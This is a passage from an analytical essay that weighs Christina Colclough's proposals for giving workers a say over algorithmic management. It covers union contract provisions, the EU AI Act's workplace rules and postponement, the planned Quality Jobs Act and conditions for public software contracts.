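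This fits Colclough's argument, but a well-run firm may both consult its staff and choose better software, in which case consultation would accompany good results without causing them. Also, neither of the two industries surveyed resembles the homecare and court services that PSI's members work in.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD study by Milanez, comes closer to testing cause and effect. In an experiment at three German manufacturing firms, Milanez varied the design of a simulated system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives were able to agree on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains while improving jobs. The legal scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, report this as a finding that consultation preserved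 the gains. Milanez's wording is more careful, since the participants judged a simulation rather than a system in use. German works councils also have legal powers that most of PSI's trainees lack.

The TUC (2026) goes much further and blames AI's missing productivity gains largely on excluding workers from decisions. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, the use of worker voice to get AI that supports workers "remains largely unstudied".

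The best figures on collective agreements come from the United States. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Thirty-eight percent said that their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Twenty-three percent reported a duty to notify workers, the most common provision, and only 12 percent reported a right to correct data. Another 42 percent did not know whether their contract had any such provision.

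Members who reported provisions were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a meaningful say in how their employer used technology. In an appendix from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), each additional provision was associated with a score 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale of members' agreement that they had a say, after adjusting for workers' characteristics, sector and union.

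Hertel-Fernandez says the link is not causal. He relied on what members believed about their contracts and did not check the contracts themselves. Active members are more likely both to know their contract and to feel that they have a say, which could produce much of the pattern. Notification, explanation, access and correction were all associated with a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection and the right to dispute decisions were not. This odd result may arise because the survey measured how much influence members felt they had, and a ban on tracking may protect a driver well without making her feel consulted.

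Unions that had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have won a provision, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. This lends some support to the warning by Dencik and colleagues that data rights depend on union power. A good list of questions is probably more useful to a union that can strike.

### Objections to co-governance

Most workers have no union to ask these questions for them. In the United States, only about one in ten workers belongs to a union, and Hertel-Fernandez found that the sectors with the most contract provisions were not those with the most monitoring. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* both recommend sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. Such an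 agreement could set a minimum visit length for every homecare company, but someone would still have to do Colclough's work locally to judge whether a particular company's software treats its carers fairly.

Training can reduce a lack of expertise. Some unions have invested in it for years, and the American hospitality union UNITE HERE has run a technology programme since 2018, according to AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. Lack of time is harder to fix. The chief executive who told Colclough that a new tool arrived every four months would have 27 questions to work through three times a year, as would the steward. Colclough lets users skip questions, but a union would do better to sort its employer's systems by risk first and use the full list only for those that affect pay, hours, discipline or dismissal.

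Vendors and their customers may also refuse to answer. One of Colclough's TUC interviewees mentioned a freedom of information request for the names of a system's developers and vendors, which the authorities had rejected as commercially sensitive. She replied that the EU's Court of Justice had just ruled that people may learn who receives their data, and that British employers would have to comply. She was too confident, because British courts may consider EU rulings made after 2020 but are not bound by them. Her other reply is a clause barring employers from using systems that their managers cannot explain. Read strictly, the clause would exclude most modern AI, because even the developers cannot fully explain its outputs. It is workable if managers only have to give the main factors behind a decision. For many purposes, a union also does not need the vendor's secrets, since the quarterly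 figures in the homecare clause would show unequal treatment without access to the code.

Figures on results also help when a system changes after the agreement. Colclough argues for repeated checks because machine-learning systems can learn to do things wrongly, and her example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool had learned from past applications to mark down those that contained the word "women's", though Colclough writes, incorrectly, that it hired only men. A good check before use could have caught that bias, so the example supports the initial check in her model better than the repeated ones. The Ola case is better evidence for repeated checks, because the company's rules had changed by the time the drivers won their explanation.

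Finally, employers claim the right to manage. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), a union official in British Columbia says employers are "flat out refusing to bargain AI language" because the technology is moving too fast. She answers that her union's agreement for film and theatre workers already defines AI and protects members from some of its effects. Some employers also fear delay. Martin Krzywdzinski, a German researcher quoted in heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, concedes that consulting a works council can slow a rollout but considers the time well spent. Consulting workers just before installation would take little time, but Aloisi and De Stefano argue that it gives them no real influence.

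The strength of the employers' claim depends on which of Colclough's proposals is at issue. The 27 questions leave every decision with management, but the governance body in the TUC report would have the final say on technical changes, while another of her clauses would keep management liable for all harm, intended or not. An employer could fairly object to being liable for a decision it did not control. Colclough does not address this objection. The German model offers a partial answer, since employers there stay legally responsible for technology that a works council can block. Her governance body would also need a way to break deadlocks, which arbitration boards do in Germany.

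## Her proposals for European AI law and public procurement

Co-governance works only where an employer agrees to it, and most workers have no union to press for it. Colclough therefore wants European law to require it and public bodies to demand it from the companies that sell them software.

### Ethics principles, self-assessment and standards

Colclough does not expect companies to restrain themselves. "It doesn't pay to be good," she told Pondering AI. As an example, she said there was no program to check whether a company was keeping to its collective agreement. She also complained that principles for ethical AI address businesses, consumers and to some extent governments, but leave out workers. Her own 2017 list of principles is an exception, but she wrote it for unions to use in negotiations, not for companies to sign.

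She calls the claim that regulation stifles innovation "nonsense", because some of the most regulated economies are also among the most innovative. This shows that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but not that any particular rule has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

While serving on the Global Partnership on AI, Colclough noticed governments talking more and more about certificates and standards, under which a vendor whose system passes a check may sell it throughout the market. She asked how anyone can certify a product that keeps changing. She also said that standards bodies are "99.9% industry dominated" and closed to the public, and that an ISO standard costs tens of thousands of dollars, and she asked whether this is "a privatization of regulation."

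Some of this is exaggerated. A copy of an ISO standard usually costs no more than a few hundred dollars, though certification can cost far more. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) can take part in European standard-setting, although only national standards bodies vote. But events have supported her main point. The EU asked two private standards bodies to write technical standards for its AI Act, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so workers are still waiting for legal protection while the standards are unfinished.

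Colclough said the draft Act let management assess its own systems for managing workers and gave the authorities no right to see the result. The adopted Act is stricter. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) explain in *AI at Work* that the vendor makes the main assessment, employers must monitor the system in use, and some national authorities can demand the documentation. But a vendor of hiring software can generally still assess its own product without an outside inspector. Colclough thought it "weird" that consumer products face tougher checks. Some do, such as medical devices, but a vendor of credit-scoring software can also assess its own product.

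Colclough distrusts voluntary measures, yet she sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, whose recommendations no company has to follow. She does not appear to have explained publicly how she reconciles the two, beyond the hope she expressed on joining that AI could benefit both management and workers. Such seats can be useful, since she learned of the certification plans through one. But a union voice on the board may also make voluntary commitments look more adequate than she thinks they are.

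### What the EU AI Act gives workers

The AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others it calls high-risk. The high-risk list includes software for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers, allocating their tasks, and monitoring or evaluating them. An employer who uses such software must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand and ensure human oversight. Workers have a right to an explanation of decisions based on the software's output, even when a manager made the final decision. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the software's effects on fundamental rights, but most private employers need not.

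The 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is of little use before then.

The bans have applied since February 2025. An employer may not use AI to infer emotions from the biometric data of workers or job applicants, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not use biometric data to deduce who belongs to a trade union. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier report that the official guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly, so it does not cover monitoring stress levels. But the guidelines allow emotion recognition in training if the personnel department does not see the results. Because the ban concerns biometric data, it does not apply to software that judges the tone of a worker's emails. Anyone can complain to a national authority about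 a breach, but the authority has no duty to investigate.

The high-risk rules also let a vendor escape most of the duties by deciding that its employment software poses no significant risk. The Act as adopted closes this loophole for systems that profile people, which should include most software that scores workers.

The Act also lets the EU and its member states adopt rules more favourable to workers. German works councils keep their powers, and a national parliament could enact much of what Colclough wants without waiting for the EU.

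### Three principles for a stronger law

In *Protecting Workers' Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, an article for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Colclough calls for a separate EU law on AI at work. She would base it on mandatory inclusive governance, a reverse burden of proof, and a right to be free from algorithmic manipulation.

The law Colclough proposes would make inclusive governance, her later name for co-governance, compulsory. The AI Act only requires employers to inform workers. A legal duty would cover workplaces where no union has won an agreement, but someone would still have to represent the workers there. Her wording, "workers and/or their legitimate representatives", would let an employer consult a few employees of its own choosing, so the law would need to require that representatives be elected.

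Colclough told Pondering AI that the Dutch government had to step down over a discriminatory system in its social services, and that representatives of the people affected would have noticed the discrimination much earlier. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. But the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017, and the government did not resign until January 2021. Because those with the power to stop the system did not act on what was already known, the case is a better argument for letting a governance body suspend a system than for giving it a voice.

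A reverse burden of proof would make the employer show that a system did no harm. Colclough wants this because employers and vendors have information about the system that workers lack. European discrimination law already contains a similar rule. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the European Court of Justice considered a Danish company whose pay system its employees could not understand. The court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning suits a secret algorithm. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes another such rule for gig workers, the Platform Work Directive's rebuttable presumption of employment, under which a platform that appears to control its workers must prove that they are not employees.

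In both areas, though, the worker's side must first present some facts. Suppose a warehouse employs 80 women and 120 men, and its software selects 14 of the women (17.5 percent) and six of the men (five percent) for dismissal. A court would probably ask the employer to explain the difference. Colclough writes that it should "never be down to the workers" to prove a violation, which seems to remove this first step, and she would apply the rule to every kind of harm. Although an employer can explain how it chose 20 people for dismissal, it cannot prove that its software never caused anyone stress.

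A workable law would keep the first step, give workers the figures they need to take it, and extend the rule beyond discrimination to matters such as unsafe workloads. It would also affect what employers buy, because a company would risk losing any case about a system its vendor refused to explain.

The right to be free from algorithmic manipulation is the most radical of the three principles and the least developed. Colclough calls inferences manipulative because they are opaque and affect people's lives, but manipulation usually means steering what someone does, as when an app offers a tired driver a bonus just as she is about to log off. A low score may be unfair without being manipulative in this sense. The AI Act already bans harmful manipulation by AI, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*.

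The right Colclough proposes would include an "ultimate right to reject AI systems at work". In a footnote, she defines AI as broadly as she defines algorithmic systems, so the right would cover a hospital's rota program. If individual nurses could refuse the program, someone would have to plan their shifts by hand and fit everyone else's around them. If the staff held the right together, a majority could impose the program on nurses who objected. Colclough does not say whether she means an individual or a collective right. At the end of the article she describes a narrower right, to say no "if our rights are violated", but she does not say who decides whether they have been violated.

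An individual right to refuse also has the weakness Colclough finds in consent, since a worker who fears for her job will not use it. A ban would protect workers better against some practices. Colclough cites Shoshana Zuboff's call to ban markets in predictions about people's behaviour, and such a ban would not require workers to object. The broad definition is reasonable for duties that are easy to meet, such as telling staff which programs use their data, but a right to refuse needs a narrower one, limited to systems that can seriously affect someone's job, pay or health.

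### Is existing law enough?

Employers' organisations say the EU needs no new law. Their best argument is that many rules already bind a company that introduces, say, scheduling software. The GDPR has rules on impact assessments, a 1989 directive requires consultation on how new technology will affect health and safety, and larger employers must consult on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Discrimination law applies whatever tool the employer uses. In a debate at the European Economic and Social Committee (2025), an EU advisory body, Isabel Yglesias counted 116 EU instruments that cover AI, particularly at work, and argued that enforcing them should come first.

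The number of laws supports the complaint of BDA (2026), the German employers' confederation, that companies face a complex set of rules, though it doesn't measure how well those laws protect anyone. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, raises an objection that applies directly to Colclough's definition. It says that large industrial companies have planned shifts by computer for decades, and that a law on all algorithmic tools would burden software that has posed no risk to workers. It wants rules to depend on how a company uses a system and how severe the harm could be.

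The argument that existing law already protects workers has become weaker since parts of the AI Act were delayed. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI in the workplace* (2025) praised the Act's "robust safeguards" for workers, but most of them will not apply until December 2027. The law also has gaps that enforcement cannot fill. Aloisi and De Stefano, who share much of Colclough's criticism, note that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets, and that the AI Act does not cover tools outside its definition of AI. They cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and job strain, though employers may also monitor more where strain is already high. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that it is unclear whether introducing AI counts as a "substantial change" that requires consultation.

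Aloisi and De Stefano's demands are more precise than Colclough's third principle. They want bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, a right to independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Such a law could answer most of Bitkom's objection, because it would have little effect on an ordinary shift planner.

### The Quality Jobs Act

In December 2025, members of the European Parliament adopted a resolution on algorithmic management by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Accounts differ on whether it called for legislation. Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, that it called for a directive. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new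 rules for AI* that members had removed a call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right. The Commission replied that any EU action must add clear value and avoid duplicating the GDPR and the AI Act, as Paulic reported for Agence Europe.

The Commission has since planned a chapter on algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act, which would also cover areas such as subcontracting and health and safety. Its second consultation of unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the ETUC called the options too timid because they included non-legislative measures. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped for adoption in early December.

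Adoption by the Commission would only start the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to 2 December 2026, the deadline for countries to write it into national law. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) that it gives people who work through platforms rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. Warehouse and office workers in ordinary jobs may have to wait until the 2030s for similar rights.

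### Six principles for public contracts

Public bodies can set conditions for their suppliers much sooner than legislators can change the law. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), edited by Vinge and Fjaestad, Colclough and Hannah Johnston propose six principles for doing so. They want the EU to make these principles mandatory when it revises its procurement directive, but unions can also negotiate for them contract by contract.

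| Principle | What the contract would require | What the AI Act requires of public employers from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Plain information on a system's purpose, data and workings, and on who oversees it | Notice to workers and an explanation of some decisions |
| Environmental and rights assessments | Both assessments, before and during use, with the people affected, and open to the public | A rights assessment, with only a summary in a public database |
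| Inclusive governance | A role for workers and citizens for as long as the system is in use | Human oversight, but no role for workers |
| Public access and control | Access to data and programming, and the power to change the algorithm | No general power to change it |
| No resale or reuse of data | Use for the contract's purpose only, and storage in Europe | No general ban |
| Competence | Training for managers and workers, with information from the developer | A general article on AI literacy |

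If a council bought the homecare scheduling system that Johnston and Colclough imagined, the purchase contract could let the council change the weight of clients' ratings, require the vendor to supply figures on visit lengths, and forbid it to train other products on carers' data. The contract would bind the vendor, which a collective agreement with the council cannot do, and would apply from the day of signing, whether or not the software counted as AI.

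This approach has precedents. Around 2020, the city of Amsterdam drew up standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, which became a basis for the EU's model clauses.

Some of the six principles need redrafting. Colclough and Johnston want "joint data control" between the public service and the company, so that the public service stays in charge. Under the GDPR this could weaken the public service's control, because a vendor that merely processes data for a council must follow the council's instructions, whereas a joint controller helps decide what the data are for. Storing data in Europe offers limited protection when the vendor is American, because American law can require the company to hand over data it holds abroad. No council will get the power to rewrite a large language model that thousands of other customers use, but a council could ask for logs, test results and the right to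 switch off particular functions.

Colclough and Johnston present the principles as award criteria, for which bidders earn points, so a bidder could easily win on price without meeting them. For example, price might count for 70 points and quality for 30, with the cheapest bid getting all 70 points for price. Vendor A asks €1 million, refuses access to its software and earns 10 points for quality, for a total of 80. Vendor B grants access and earns 28 points for quality, but it asks €1.4 million, so it gets 50 points for price and loses with 78. If access is a condition of the contract, vendor A must grant it or drop out. The ban on reselling data should also be a condition.

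The council in this example would pay €400,000 more, which it could otherwise spend on carers. Colclough and Johnston accept that inclusive governance takes time and resources, but reply that the promised savings from digital systems leave out social and environmental costs. That is a reason to count those costs, but they may be smaller than the extra price. A sensible buyer would apply all six principles to systems that affect people's jobs or benefits, and only a few to a program for booking meeting rooms.

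Strict conditions may also drive bidders away, particularly from small towns that matter little to a large vendor. Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026), which Colclough wrote with Jan Willem Goudriaan and Simon Vinge, stresses that public bodies in Europe spend about €2 trillion a year. But that money is split among many separate buyers and goes to everything from roads to medicines. Towns would have more influence if they bought software together. The article mentions that governments in France and Germany have decided to replace American software. This shows that large buyers can change suppliers, although the governments wanted to reduce dependence on American companies rather than to protect workers.

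The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), which Goudriaan leads, sponsored the article. The article's conditions include fair tax and public ownership, which the chapter's do not, but leave out competence, which the staff who enforce a contract need. The two additions are harder to write into a tender. EU law requires award criteria to relate to what the authority is buying, and a company's lawful tax planning has little to do with its scheduling software. Public ownership is an alternative to buying from a private company, so it can hardly be a condition for the seller. According to the article, existing procurement law already allows for all these concerns, which is more convincing for rights assessments than for tax.

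Enforcement is the main weakness of any such contract. The parties are the public body and the vendor, so carers who discover a breach generally cannot sue over it. Their employer can, but it may not want to disrupt a service or admit that it made a bad purchase. Colclough and Johnston suggest a joint body to receive complaints, and would require the public service and the developer to prove that the system works lawfully. The contract should also let the union request an independent audit, and let the council withhold payment until the vendor has fixed any problems the audit finds.
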